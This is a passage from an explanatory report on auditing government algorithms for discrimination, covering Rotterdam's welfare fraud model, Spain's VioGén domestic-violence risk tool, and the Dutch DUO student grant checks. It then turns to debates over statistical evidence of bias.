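The grounds for action are strongest when a disparity and reported harm come from the same stage of the process. If the immigrants had complained only about rude investigators, their complaints would have deserved an answer but would not have explained the suspensions. When the cases come from the same stage as the disparity, the auditor can conclude that the process disadvantages the group and explain how.

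Sometimes the statistics show a disparity but nobody reports harm. The auditor can then conclude that outcomes differ, but should ask whether the people affected could have noticed and reported any harm. Jobseekers left off a shortlist rarely learn why, and a claimant may be too frightened to complain. The disparity may also be harmless. For example, an agency may phone older claimants more often than younger ones to remind them of deadlines, and the older claimants may be glad of the call. The auditor would still have to ask younger claimants whether they had missed deadlines because they weren't reminded.

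People may also report harm where the statistics show no disparity, and their cases still prove that the harm happened. If the agency suspended 60% of both groups, the ratio of their suspension rates would be 1, but far more people would miss their rent. The auditor may conclude that the process hurts people, but not that it hurts one group more than another. The finding of no disparity also depends on whether the auditor compared the right groups at the right stage, with enough people and trustworthy labels.

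If neither method finds a problem, the auditor may say only that this search found none. The auditor should also report the minimum detectable effect (about 11 percentage points for suspensions in the example), whom they interviewed, and who did not take part.

When the statistics and case studies conflict, the auditor should first check that they cover the same people, stage and period. An agency might record an average suspension of ten days while claimants describe six weeks, because the agency counts until it approves a payment and claimants count until the money arrives. If the conflict remains, the auditor should rely more on the statistics for how common something is, and more on the cases for how it happened and how it affected people. Harvard Catalyst advises researchers to discuss such divergence, so an auditor shouldn't hide it in an average or leave out the weaker evidence.

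### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

In Rotterdam, journalists used interviews to help decide what to test. From 2017 to 2021, the city ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients with a machine-learning model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. Each year it investigated the highest-scoring recipients, 1,000 on average. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) explains that Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities to share its code. The city later handed over the model too.

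The model used 315 inputs, including age, sex, language skills, the length of a person's last relationship and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about a person, and each new tree corrected the errors of earlier ones. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally included it in the code of a web page of charts.

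The reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who had been investigated for fraud. They combined these interviews with tests of individual inputs to build profiles such as "Sara", a single mother short of money, and "Yusef", a migrant who shares a home.

To isolate the effect of sex, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data. The reporters changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, kept all other inputs the same, and ran both copies through the model. They counted a score as a flag if it exceeded the cut-off for the top 10% of the original data. They used the same method for whole profiles.

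| Comparison | How many times as likely to receive a flag |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 |

Changing one input at a time also helped the reporters separate causes. In the original data, parents were 1.7 times as common among people with high scores as in the data overall. When the reporters changed everyone's record to show one child, the flagging rate rose to only 1.09 times its expected level. Most of the overrepresentation of parents therefore came from inputs that tend to accompany parenthood, such as a past relationship.

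The experiment shows how the model responded to those characteristics, but not how many innocent mothers it flagged, because the city withheld the labels. The profiles also include some improbable people, such as a pensioner with a toddler. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the city's random checks, so the ratios might differ among ordinary recipients.

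Age influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people scored higher. But people under 27 made up only 0.4% of the training data (52 people), compared with about 7% of the city's recipients, so the model's scores for them were based on very little data.

The reporters also worked with a local newspaper to trace people whom the model had flagged. They describe Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two, whom the city investigated repeatedly although she had done nothing wrong. She says the investigations damaged her mental and physical health. But Rotterdam also chose people through random samples and themed checks, so only her file could show which of her investigations began with a score from the model.

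Rotterdam accepted the overall finding of bias and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It also agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. It had changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021.

### Could the city have seen it coming?

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that the city could have identified the bias before using the model. It recommends a *category analysis*, in which researchers identify the assumptions about people behind each input and compare them with the institution's history. An auditor can do this before a system has produced any outcomes to measure.

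The Rotterdam inputs included a mother's age when she had her first child, her number of children, the length of her relationship and whether she had met the Dutch language requirement. Van Schie and colleagues connect these inputs to older ideas about who deserves help. European welfare states had designed benefits for households with a male breadwinner, and publicly funded Dutch research in the 1970s linked Surinamese and Antillean families with single motherhood and reliance on welfare. Hardly any of the inputs described what a person had done, and none recorded how much benefit they received or whether they met the legal conditions for it.

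The argument is persuasive about the language inputs. Rotterdam's Court of Audit also identified fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination, and it did so without an experiment. The analysis can also show that a fix is incomplete. By 2021 the city had removed the input for being a woman but kept the mother's age at first birth, which could still reveal a person's sex.

But van Schie and colleagues already knew the results when they read the list, which made the dangerous inputs easier to spot. A list also doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the score. Lighthouse Reports found that Turkish speakers were under-represented among people with high scores, which few readers of the list would have guessed. A category analysis is therefore a good way to choose what to test, like the interviews in an exploratory design, but it can't replace testing.

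Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, more than a year before the newsroom obtained it, so the chapter is also wrong to credit the journalists with ending its use in 2023.

### VioGén and the women it scores

Eticas did its two kinds of research in parallel when it audited VioGén, a system that Spanish police use after a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and the software adds up the weighted answers to estimate the risk of another attack. The risk level ranges from "unappreciated", or negligible, to "extreme", and determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may raise the level but not lower it, and they accept the software's rating about 95% of the time.

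The Interior Ministry did not accept an offer of a free, confidential audit, so Eticas worked from outside with the Ana Bella Foundation, which runs a network of more than 27,000 survivors. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) draws on telephone interviews with 31 women the police had assessed between 2019 and 2021, a survey of seven lawyers, and interviews with two representatives of the foundation.

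More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Many had answered it soon after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack during the questions and went to hospital. About a third never learned their risk level. Police in one city told a migrant woman to go back to her country and refused her complaint. This failure came before VioGén had any data to score. She travelled to another city, where officers took the complaint and VioGén rated her at high risk.

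Overall, 48% of the women judged the experience negatively, 19% judged it positively and the rest gave a mixed verdict. All seven lawyers had little trust in the system. Eticas cautions that the sample does not represent all women in VioGén, but says that the problems produce poor or biased inputs in 80% of cases. The interviews cannot support that figure, because a woman's complaint about the questions doesn't show that the officer recorded wrong answers.

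Eticas drew its statistics from public court records of women killed by partners or former partners between 2009 and 2019 in the regions that use VioGén. Of these women, 126 had gone to the police, and 55 of those had received a protection order. Orders had gone to 48 of the 100 women with children and 6 of the 21 without. Eticas concluded that VioGén systematically gave women without children lower risk scores.

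That conclusion goes well beyond the data. The records contained protection orders, which judges grant, but no risk scores. The gap of 19 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to 41, so chance could account for it. Eticas also had no records of women who survived, so it could not test how well the police had distinguished between levels of danger.

A simpler, more informative count shows that another 347 women, or 73% of those killed, had never reported their partner, so a better questionnaire could not have saved them. In interviews that help explain this, women described depending on a partner's income, fearing deportation, and worrying that a restraining order would leave their children alone with a violent father during visits. But the count of deaths ends in 2019 and the interviewees entered the system from 2019 onwards, so the explanation comes from different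 women and mostly from later years.

### Later evidence and the official response

*The New York Times* later obtained some of the missing scores. The Star's reprint of its article, *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reports that 55 of 98 women (56%) whose scores appeared in judicial reviews had a negligible or low rating before their deaths. In 2024, 83% of all active cases had those ratings. By a rough calculation, killings were nearly four times as frequent per case at the higher levels, even though those women received more protection. The score therefore seems to help distinguish higher-risk cases, but it missed more than half of these deaths.

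One case shows how a low score can affect a later decision. Stefany González Escarraman went to court with a black eye in 2016, the day after VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The judge refused a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state.

Another woman, Luz, told the reporters that fear and shame had kept her from giving the police full answers, and that VioGén repeatedly rated her as low risk. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection. Her experience supports the concern about the quality of the answers that Eticas drew from its interviews.

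The ministry objected that the scores of women who died are misleading, since some died more than a year after the first assessment and others were killed by a different partner. Part of this objection is fair, because an old score is poor evidence of a failed prediction. The ministry also credited VioGén with reducing violence. Government figures show that repeat attacks fell from 40% of cases to 15%, but without a comparison group, they don't show how much VioGén contributed.

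Officials were less willing to discuss the Eticas audit. In November 2022 Eticas requested technical documents, anonymised data and any official audits. According to Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno's *Resolución reclamación art. 24 LTAIBG* (2023), a decision by Spain's transparency council, the ministry replied that it would provide a descriptive report but not the data, saying that even anonymised records could identify people and endanger public security. It added that it could not judge the scientific reliability of what it called a "supposed" external audit. The council partly upheld the complaint in August 2023.

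In 2024 the interior minister still expressed "absolute confidence" in VioGén. The government overhauled the programme in January 2025 after scrutiny of its effectiveness, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025). Eticas had contributed to that scrutiny, but the timing does not show that its audit caused the overhaul.

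### Who decides what the findings mean

*Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) cites a survey of 189 people involved in algorithm audits, which found that practitioners relied mainly on quantitative tools. An audit team of statisticians could easily treat the numbers as the finding and the interviews as illustration. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues want community members to lead the analysis where it concerns their own experience, and auditors to explain the technical parts clearly enough for the community to question them.

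People need to know about a system before they can interpret its results. Eticas studied RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, and found that prisoners were the least aware that it existed. Prison staff didn't understand how it worked and felt unable to contradict it.

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) examined whether people without technical training can judge such systems well. They asked volunteers to assess up to three of 13 public-sector AI systems from short descriptions. They report results for 110 participants, although their demographic breakdown covers 130. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk. They also tended to give higher risk ratings to the systems that the researchers considered more harmful.

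The participants' coverage was patchier. On average they identified about 52% of the groups on the researchers' list for each system, but they identified parents only 29% of the time when parents were on the list, and age groups 43% of the time. Parenthood and age were central to the bias in Rotterdam, so a panel like this one might have missed much of it. The researchers' list may also be incomplete, since participants may have thought of risks that the researchers overlooked.

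The study provides little evidence about affected communities, because Jackson and colleagues recruited online workers who may never have encountered the systems. The participants had passed a short test on AI bias and read sample answers from a fictional social worker, which probably drew their attention to disadvantaged groups. They also worked alone, whereas a community panel would discuss its conclusions. The results support using such panels alongside a systematic search for disparities, which could find groups that nobody thinks to name.

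Even a capable panel achieves little if officials have already decided what to do. Amsterdam consulted its council of welfare clients and then ran the experiment the council had asked it to stop. An agency can invite people to one meeting, change nothing and still say its system was developed through consultation. Paying participants and showing them a draft would make consultation more useful, but would not oblige the agency to act on what they say.

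Rakova and Dobbe argue that audits should come with meaningful access to redress. In the benefits example, the agency could agree in advance to answer each of the panel's recommendations in writing, let the panel publish its disagreements, and reopen the cases of people who had wrongly lost their payments. An outsider could then compare the final plan with the one from before the first meeting. If the groups, harms and remedies are unchanged and the agency gave no reasons for rejecting the panel's advice, the participation was probably a formality.

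## What did the combination reveal about Dutch student grant checks?

One investigation that did lead to redress concerned student grants in the Netherlands. DUO, the government agency that pays the grants, gives students more money if they live away from their parents. Some students claim the higher grant while living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO looked for these students using a scoring formula, selection by its staff and home visits.

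### How DUO chose whom to visit

Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report that DUO commissioned from a Dutch non-profit, sets out the formula:

Risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two highest, 1.0 for universities of applied sciences and 0.8 for research universities. R2 depends on the student's age and the distance to the parents' address, and tends to be highest for young students registered close to home. R3 can add points if DUO's records and the municipality's disagree about age. A student with 80 points for R2 and none for R3 would score 96 in the lowest vocational levels and 64 at a research university.

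Scores ran from 0 to 180. DUO divided them into five risk categories, and put students in a sixth, "unknown", if it didn't know how far they lived from their parents. The formula didn't include nationality or ethnicity. Officials had chosen the factors by 2010, relying on experience and what they called common sense. They set the weights using data on 934 students, but kept no record of how they picked those students.

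An employee then went through each region's list of students, roughly from highest to lowest score, and decided whom outside inspectors should visit. If DUO concluded that a student was misusing the grant, it could reclaim the money and fine the student.

### What the lawyers' files could show

In June 2023 the investigative platform Investico, the broadcaster NOS and a higher education news agency published a survey of 32 lawyers about clients whom DUO had accused of misuse. Of the 376 clients, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background.

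That was a good reason to start an audit. Official statistics later showed that 28.3% of grant recipients had a migration background in 2014, so a random draw of 376 recipients would have included about 106 people with one. Chance could not explain the actual number, 367. The imbalance had to come from either DUO's process or the way people came to hire a lawyer.

The count could not separate those explanations. A student became one of these clients only after DUO had selected them and found misuse, and the student had hired a lawyer to fight the decision. Suppose DUO had penalised 600 students with a migration background, of whom 360 hired a lawyer, and 400 other students, of whom 20 did. People with a migration background would make up about 95% of the clients but only 60% of those penalised. The lawyers' files also contained nothing about students DUO had not selected, so nobody could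 calculate a selection rate from them.

Even so, the lawyers noticed a pattern that DUO had missed in its own complaints procedure. After the news reports, DUO's staff searched eleven years of objections and appeals by hand and found only two that raised profiling or the method of selection, according to *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), an inquiry by the consultancy PwC for the education ministry. A lawyer with a dozen clients who received visits can see what they have in common, while each student knows only about their own visit.

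DUO stopped using the formula on 21 June 2023 and later switched to random checks. DUO's *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) acknowledges that the agency could have looked into the problem sooner. In 2022, DUO had told the minister that it did not use nationality in its checks, but that it might have a blind spot and should ask a third party to investigate. It had not yet done so when the story broke.

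### Two inquiries without the students' backgrounds

DUO does not record migration background. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, could add it to DUO's records, but had not supplied the data when Algorithm Audit and PwC finished their first reports. The two organisations handled the missing data differently.

Algorithm Audit used statistics to test whether the formula's criteria were any good, drawing on two random samples of students whom DUO had checked regardless of their score. It decided not to estimate students' backgrounds.

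| Random sample | Misuse in the two highest risk categories | Misuse in all other categories |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, all types of education | 7 of 49 (14%) | 7 of 338 (2%) |
| 2017, vocational students only | 2 of 111 (2%) | 9 of 182 (5%) |

The difference was statistically significant in 2014 but not in 2017. A 2015 reform had ended the grant for new students in higher education, so by 2019 nearly everyone DUO visited was in vocational education. The data therefore gave some support for the formula as DUO first used it, but none for using it on the vocational students it mostly affected later. The 2017 sample, with just 11 cases of misuse, was too small to prove the formula useless.

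The auditors also compared students' scores with their chances of a visit. In 2014, students registered in the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but staff selected them at 8.3 times the average rate. For students up to a kilometre from their parents, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8. Staff seemed to give extra weight to how close students lived to their parents, which the formula had already counted.

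For the qualitative half, Algorithm Audit read more than 125 documents and held two workshops with DUO employees, whom it agreed not to name or quote. Because group pressure or hidden agendas could distort what people said in the workshops, it checked what they said against the documents. It found no sign that DUO had tested whether the formula disadvantaged any demographic group. The agency had reviewed the formula after a scandal over childcare benefits, but apparently only for direct discrimination. The qualitative work covered the formula but not the choices staff made afterwards, which the statistics had pointed to.

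PwC estimated students' backgrounds from where they lived. For 2014 and 2017 to 2022, it compared students in neighbourhoods where at least 40% of residents had a migration background with students in all other neighbourhoods. It applied the four-fifths rule in reverse, dividing the selection rate in the low-migration neighbourhoods by the rate in the high-migration ones. The process failed this test most consistently at the stage where staff selected students by hand. Thresholds between 30% and 50% gave the same result.

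Algorithm Audit had rejected this approach because students can differ greatly from their neighbours. The objection is sound, but it applies more to the size of the gap than to its existence. Neighbourhood data can be used to identify the right stage even when they badly understate the problem. Suppose DUO visits 3.1% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of all others, a ratio of 6.2. If the first group makes up half the students in high-migration neighbourhoods and an eighth elsewhere, DUO will visit 1.8% of students in those neighbourhoods and about 0.8% in the rest, a ratio of only about 2.2.

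PwC's qualitative work was broader than Algorithm Audit's. The firm conducted 52 interviews with current and former officials, inspectors and others involved in the checks, and studied about 3,500 documents. A few employees had handled the desk research, the selection and the final decision with little internal control, and nobody could reproduce their selections.

Algorithm Audit had found no sign that officials were aware of a risk of unequal treatment, but PwC found papers from February 2010 recording that the selection mainly picked out vocational students with surnames that did not sound Dutch. A note from early June 2010 listed as a risk that misuse seemed more common among minorities, and gave students of Moroccan descent as an example. The version that officials circulated three weeks later omitted those sentences. Disparity statistics could not have shown what officials had written,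 and an earlier, smaller collection of documents did not include this evidence.

### What the national statistics added

In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by origin for each step of the process. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) analyses them. A student has a non-European background if they or a parent were born outside Europe, and is of Dutch origin if they and both parents were born in the Netherlands. The ratios below come from Algorithm Audit. The percentages are approximate and are calculated from its ratios and totals.

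| Outcome in 2014 | Non-European background | Dutch origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula rates the student high risk | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Staff select the student for a visit | 3.2% | 0.52% | 6.2 |
| Visit finds no misuse | 1.3% | 0.44% | 3.0 |
| Staff select the student, among those rated high risk | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.5 |

The figures cover all 248,650 people who received the grant on 1 February 2014, so they have no sampling error, but they could still reflect mistakes in the records. DUO had earlier given Algorithm Audit extracts for 2014 and 2019 that also included data from 2013 and 2018, so the auditors had to redo their analysis.

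The formula's gap came from two of its proxies, education level and distance from the parents' address. In the two lowest vocational levels, 63% of grant recipients had a non-European background, compared with 13% at research universities. The share was more than 40% among students registered within a kilometre of their parents but in a different postcode, and 11% among those over 50 kilometres away. Age narrowed the gap, because recipients with a non-European background were older on average and the formula gave younger students more points, but not enough to cancel out the other two.

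The ratio of 3.0 compares false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose. Misuse of the student grant was rare, so innocent students made up nearly all of both groups, and their false positive rates must differ by a similar factor. If misuse was more common among students with a non-European background, the ratio of false positive rates would be slightly higher than 3.0, because that group's unnecessary visits would be divided among fewer innocent students.

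The Dutch-origin group did worse on another measure, the share of visits that found no misuse. The same totals imply that this share was more than 80% for students of Dutch origin and about 40% for students with a non-European background. This gives some reason to think that DUO staff needed less evidence to send an inspector to a student of Dutch origin, but it relies on the inspectors' findings. PwC found minutes from 2013 in which DUO's own team noted "a certain bias" in inspectors' reports, and Algorithm Audit could not test the visits themselves. Even if every finding was correct, innocent students with a non-European background were still three times as likely to be visited as innocent students of Dutch origin.

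### The step between the score and the visit

The gap at the manual stage was much larger than the formula can explain. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to get a visit. Staff selected about 5.6% of high-risk students and 0.4% of everyone else. If they had applied those rates regardless of background, the ratio would have been about 1.7, because students with a non-European background were more likely to have high scores.

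Staff worked from the top of the list, so score differences within the high-risk group explain a little more of the disparity. But students with a non-European background made up 43.5% of the highest risk category and 73.9% of the high-risk students staff selected. Random selection from the highest category alone would have produced a far more even result.

The 2019 figures show even more clearly why audits should look beyond the software. The formula was slightly less likely that year to rate students with a non-European background as high risk (a ratio of 0.9), but staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select them. An auditor who tested only the formula, and only for the group as a whole, would have found nothing wrong.

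The 0.9 was an average across two different groups of students. DUO often did not know where the parents of students born outside Europe lived, so it put many of these students in the "unknown" category, which had a score of zero. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were overrepresented in the high-risk categories in both years.

The work instructions partly explain what staff did. Employees were supposed to look for students who had registered near their parents, with a family with small children, with unrelated elderly people, or in a home with less than 12 square metres per resident. Distance from the parents therefore counted twice, in the formula and again in the manual selection. PwC cites official research showing that the children of Turkish-Dutch and Moroccan-Dutch parents tend to live much closer to home after moving out than children of parents without a migration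 background.

The exemptions probably contributed to the disparity too. In 2013 DUO checked 366 residents of student houses in Groningen, found little misuse and ran into practical and legal difficulties, so it stopped checking student houses. The decision was reasonable on its face, but residents of these houses usually choose their new housemates, which can lead to discrimination, and PwC notes that students without a migration background are overrepresented there. Exempting student houses meant that a larger share of the visits went to other students.

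The lists gave each student's name, so an employee could have guessed at ethnicity. PwC's interviewees also explained why searches continued among the minority group even though most checks found no misuse. They thought the checks were a useful deterrent. PwC found no document telling staff to select people for that purpose. Their explanation suggests that some of those involved knew which neighbourhoods the checks were concentrated in, but it does not establish why any employee chose a particular student.

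Algorithm Audit reports no indication that prejudiced individuals caused the disparity, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose at the manual stage, so this finding offers limited reassurance. DUO could have learned more by asking employees to repeat old selections with the names hidden. If the disparity had shrunk, names would have been part of the cause. If it had stayed the same, the instructions would have been the more likely explanation.

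### Who misused the grant, and who objected

Nobody knows whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. They made up 86.3% of the 1,240 people in the 2014 group whom DUO found misusing it. But the random sample from that year put misuse at 3.6%, or about 9,000 recipients, so DUO had caught perhaps one in seven. It found them mostly by looking in one part of the population, an effect Algorithm Audit compares to a magnifying glass, and the background of the rest is unknown. The random sample avoids this problem but contained only 14 cases of misuse, far too few to compare groups.

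Students with a non-European background also made up most of those who objected to DUO's decisions.

| Year | People who objected | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,290 | 85.2% |
| 2019 | 280 | 79.3% |
| 2021 | 200 | 80.0% |
| 2022 | 230 | 82.6% |

These shares are lower than the lawyers' 97.6%, but the figures are not directly comparable. The journalists counted any migration background, including a European one, while the official shares here cover only non-European backgrounds. Statistics Netherlands also counts someone as Dutch if only their grandparents were migrants, while a lawyer might count that person as having a migration background. Most people can object without a lawyer, so the lawyers' clients were probably not representative of everyone who fought DUO's decisions.

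The official figures help to answer the question left open by the lawyers' count. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up almost the same share of people who objected as of people found to be misusing the grant. The two counts cover slightly different students, since many people applied for the grant after 1 February, but they suggest that most of the imbalance already existed when DUO made its decisions and that a greater willingness to complain was not the main cause.

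Algorithm Audit found no bias in the objection procedure, because objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. Equal success rates do not show that the original decisions were equally sound, since a reviewer who relies on an inspector's report can repeat any error in it. The rates also exclude students who found it too difficult to object in writing, as the procedure required.

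The largest gap in the qualitative evidence is the lack of students' own accounts. PwC's list of interviewees contains officials and inspectors but no students, and Algorithm Audit's workshops were for DUO's employees. DUO did include students on a 16-member council that commented on its internal investigation. At its first meeting, the council criticised the absence of experts on diversity and inclusion, and DUO added some. The council's comments on the research plan do not replace students' accounts of home visits. The inquiries explain a good deal about how DUO selected students, but none measured how the visits, fines and repayments affected people's studies or finances.

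### Would a search without ethnic data have found it?

Algorithm Audit also used the 2014 records to test its clustering tool, which looks for groups of similar people whom a system treats differently. It gave the tool each student's education, age and distance from their parents, but no information about origin. After Algorithm Audit left out students in the "unknown" category, the tool found three clusters among 214,599 people.

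| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Main characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58,362 | 3% | 96% at research universities, 91% more than 20 km from their parents |
| 2 | 129,041 | 21% | Neither extreme |
| 3 | 27,196 | 53% | All in the two highest vocational levels, 44% within 5 km of their parents |

The third cluster points to education and distance, the two proxies that the official statistics confirmed. An agency with no data on ethnicity could have found this cluster years earlier and asked who the students in it were.

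The test was easy, though, because the tool received the same three characteristics that the formula used, so it was largely rediscovering the formula's own rules. Algorithm Audit had also set a minimum cluster size of 25,000. The two lowest vocational levels, where the share of students with a non-European background was highest, probably had only about 10,000 grant recipients, judging by the random sample, which was too few to form their own cluster. The test covered only the formula's ratings, but most of the disparity arose when staff made their selections.

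### From apology to compensation

On 1 March 2024 the government sent parliament the PwC report and Algorithm Audit's first report. The same day, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination. The national statistics did not arrive until May, so the best evidence of a disparity at the time of the apology was PwC's comparison of neighbourhoods, which PwC said could show only that bias was plausible.

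The lawyers' count was enough to make DUO stop using the formula, although it could not show where the problem lay. The neighbourhood data and internal documents were enough to prompt an apology. The national statistics then showed how large the disparity was and that most of it arose after the software had run.

In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO's method of selecting students for checks was discriminatory and unlawful, because DUO had not justified the distinctions it made. The government announced a €61 million plan to compensate students.

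## Can statistics alone show discrimination or harm?

The sixfold gap in visits did not by itself make DUO's checks unlawful, since the agency could have tried to justify it. Researchers disagree about how much anyone should have to prove beyond a gap, and about whether gaps between groups are the right thing to look for.

In *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, a public lecture at Princeton University, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2022) argues that statistical research often serves to excuse discrimination. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS had encouraged him because it provided data where there had been only anecdotes. He lost that confidence after he worked in the field and found that researchers who use quantitative methods usually overlook discrimination. He lists seven limitations of these methods as researchers now use them.

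1. Researchers assume that there is no discrimination until someone proves it.
2. They rely on snapshots, data from one system at one time.
3. The data often come from the organisation under suspicion.
4. Researchers adjust for other variables until the disparity disappears.
5. Their findings point to the wrong remedies, such as changing the people who lose out.
6. They regard their results as objective, although a typical paper involves 10 to 20 subjective choices.
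7. Policymakers come to define discrimination as whatever researchers can measure.

Narayanan thinks these quantitative methods currently do more harm than good. This is a claim about what is typical of a large field, but his lecture supports it with selected examples, not a survey of the research. He still wants researchers to use statistics, but as one kind of evidence among several. He thinks almost none of the methods' limitations are inherent, and policymakers give numbers so much weight that abandoning them would leave the subject to companies and less critical researchers.

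### Who has to prove it

About 1% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, are Black. Narayanan says that under the conventions of the field, a researcher can't conclude from this that the companies discriminate, because the *null hypothesis*, or default assumption, is that they don't. He regards this default as a choice, because researchers could instead presume discrimination when they see such a disparity and leave it to others to disprove it.

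The term "null hypothesis" covers two assumptions. In a significance test, it usually means that two groups have the same underlying rate. A small p-value counts against that assumption but doesn't explain why the rates differ. The second assumption is a default about the cause, which researchers still need after ruling out chance. Statistical theory doesn't supply this default, and Narayanan is right that researchers have chosen it themselves.

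Presuming discrimination whenever a disparity appears would be unworkable. Amsterdam's Smart Check treated non-Dutch applicants worse on some measures and Dutch applicants worse on another, so an auditor would have to presume discrimination against both groups. When base rates differ, almost every system has a gap on some measure, so the presumption would apply to nearly every agency and employer and would not help anyone decide which ones to investigate.

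American courts use a narrower presumption. Someone who sues an employer first presents evidence of discrimination, such as a disparity, without proving its cause. The employer must then show that business necessity explains the disparity. If it succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have met the same need. Employers hold the personnel files and know why they adopted their rules, so it makes sense to ask them to explain the disparity. Narayanan recommends this arrangement to researchers, although he thinks discrimination law falls far short of its ideals.

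He also wants researchers to take account of earlier evidence, and a simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a certain disparity appears at 80% of employers who discriminate and 20% of those who don't. If 10% of employers in an industry discriminate, then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, of the employers with that disparity are discriminating. If half of them discriminate, the figure is 80%. The same disparity therefore justifies different conclusions in different industries. But the calculation requires an estimate of how common discrimination is, which has to come from counting.

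### Can small biases add up to a large gap?

Black people make up about 7% of the workforce at these companies and 1% of the chief executives. Narayanan offers a simple model of how this could happen. In the model, employees are reviewed every quarter and need 20 years of good reviews to reach the top. Managers score white employees 2.5% higher than equally good Black colleagues. Over 80 reviews, the advantage compounds to 1.025⁸⁰, or about 7.2. With two reviews a year, a 5% bias gives almost the same result (1.05⁴⁰, or about 7.0).

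The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the ratio of two employees' multiplied scores, not the ratio of white to Black employees who reach the top. The two ratios match if white employees are 2.5% more likely than Black employees to remain candidates for promotion after each review. If the company instead promotes people on their average score, the white employee's advantage after 20 years is still 2.5%.

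A small gap in averages can produce a large gap at the top. Suppose employees' career average scores follow a bell curve centred on 100 for white employees and 97.5 for Black employees, and becoming chief executive takes a score that only 1 in 10,000 white employees reaches. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 5 points, a white employee is about eight times as likely as a Black employee to reach that score. If it is 10 points, the ratio is only 2.8. Narayanan's 2.5% could therefore explain a sevenfold gap, but that depends on how much scores vary and how companies promote people, which his model leaves out.

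He adds that quantitative methods can hardly detect a bias this small, because doing so would take tens of thousands of reviews. A company with 20,000 employees produces 80,000 quarterly reviews a year, so the greater obstacle is that outsiders can't see them. Promotion records might reveal more. If the climb takes eight promotions and the bias is the same at each, a sevenfold gap means Black employees win each promotion at 0.78 times the white rate, which fails the four-fifths rule. Such records would not prove bias in the reviews, because managers might score everyone's work accurately but give the best assignments to white staff.

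### What an adjustment removes

Researchers often adjust for other variables before they compare groups, and Narayanan thinks this explains away discrimination. For example, an employer might hire 50% of applicants from district X and 10% of those from district Y. In group A, 80% of applicants live in X and 20% in Y. In group B, the proportions are reversed. The table shows the result for 100 applicants from each group.

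| Applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| From district X | 40 of 80 hired (50%) | 10 of 20 hired (50%) |
| From district Y | 2 of 20 hired (10%) | 8 of 80 hired (10%) |
| All | 42 of 100 hired (42%) | 18 of 100 hired (18%) |

Group B's hiring rate is less than half of group A's, yet the gap within each district is zero.

Perhaps the employer has a depot in each district and people apply to the nearer one. The depot in X has one vacancy for every two applicants, and the depot in Y has one for every ten. The number of vacancies is a *confounder*, a separate factor that makes the recruiters look responsible for a gap they did not cause. Adjusting for district removes its effect and shows that the recruiters at each depot hired both groups at the same rate.

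Or perhaps there is only one depot, and the employer marks people down for living in Y. District is then a *mediator*, a step in the mechanism that puts group B at a disadvantage. Adjusting for it removes the disadvantage the auditor is looking for.

Both explanations produce the same table, so no calculation on these figures can distinguish them. An auditor could do so by reading a scoring manual or interviewing a recruiter.

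People may still disagree once they know the facts. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook Narayanan wrote with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, distinguishes several views of equal opportunity. On the narrow view, an employer should treat people alike if they are alike now in ways that matter for the job. On the broad view, society should be organised so that people of similar ability and ambition can achieve similar success. A middle view is that an employer should sometimes disregard differences that past injustice has caused. If applicants from Y have fewer qualifications because the district's schools were neglected, someone with the narrow view would adjust for qualifications, but someone who wants employers to disregard the effects of past injustice would not. An auditor can report the gap with and without the adjustment and explain what each figure leaves out.

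### What matched applications hold constant

Correspondence studies avoid this choice because only the name varies. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, white-sounding names drew 50% more replies, as large an effect as eight more years of experience.

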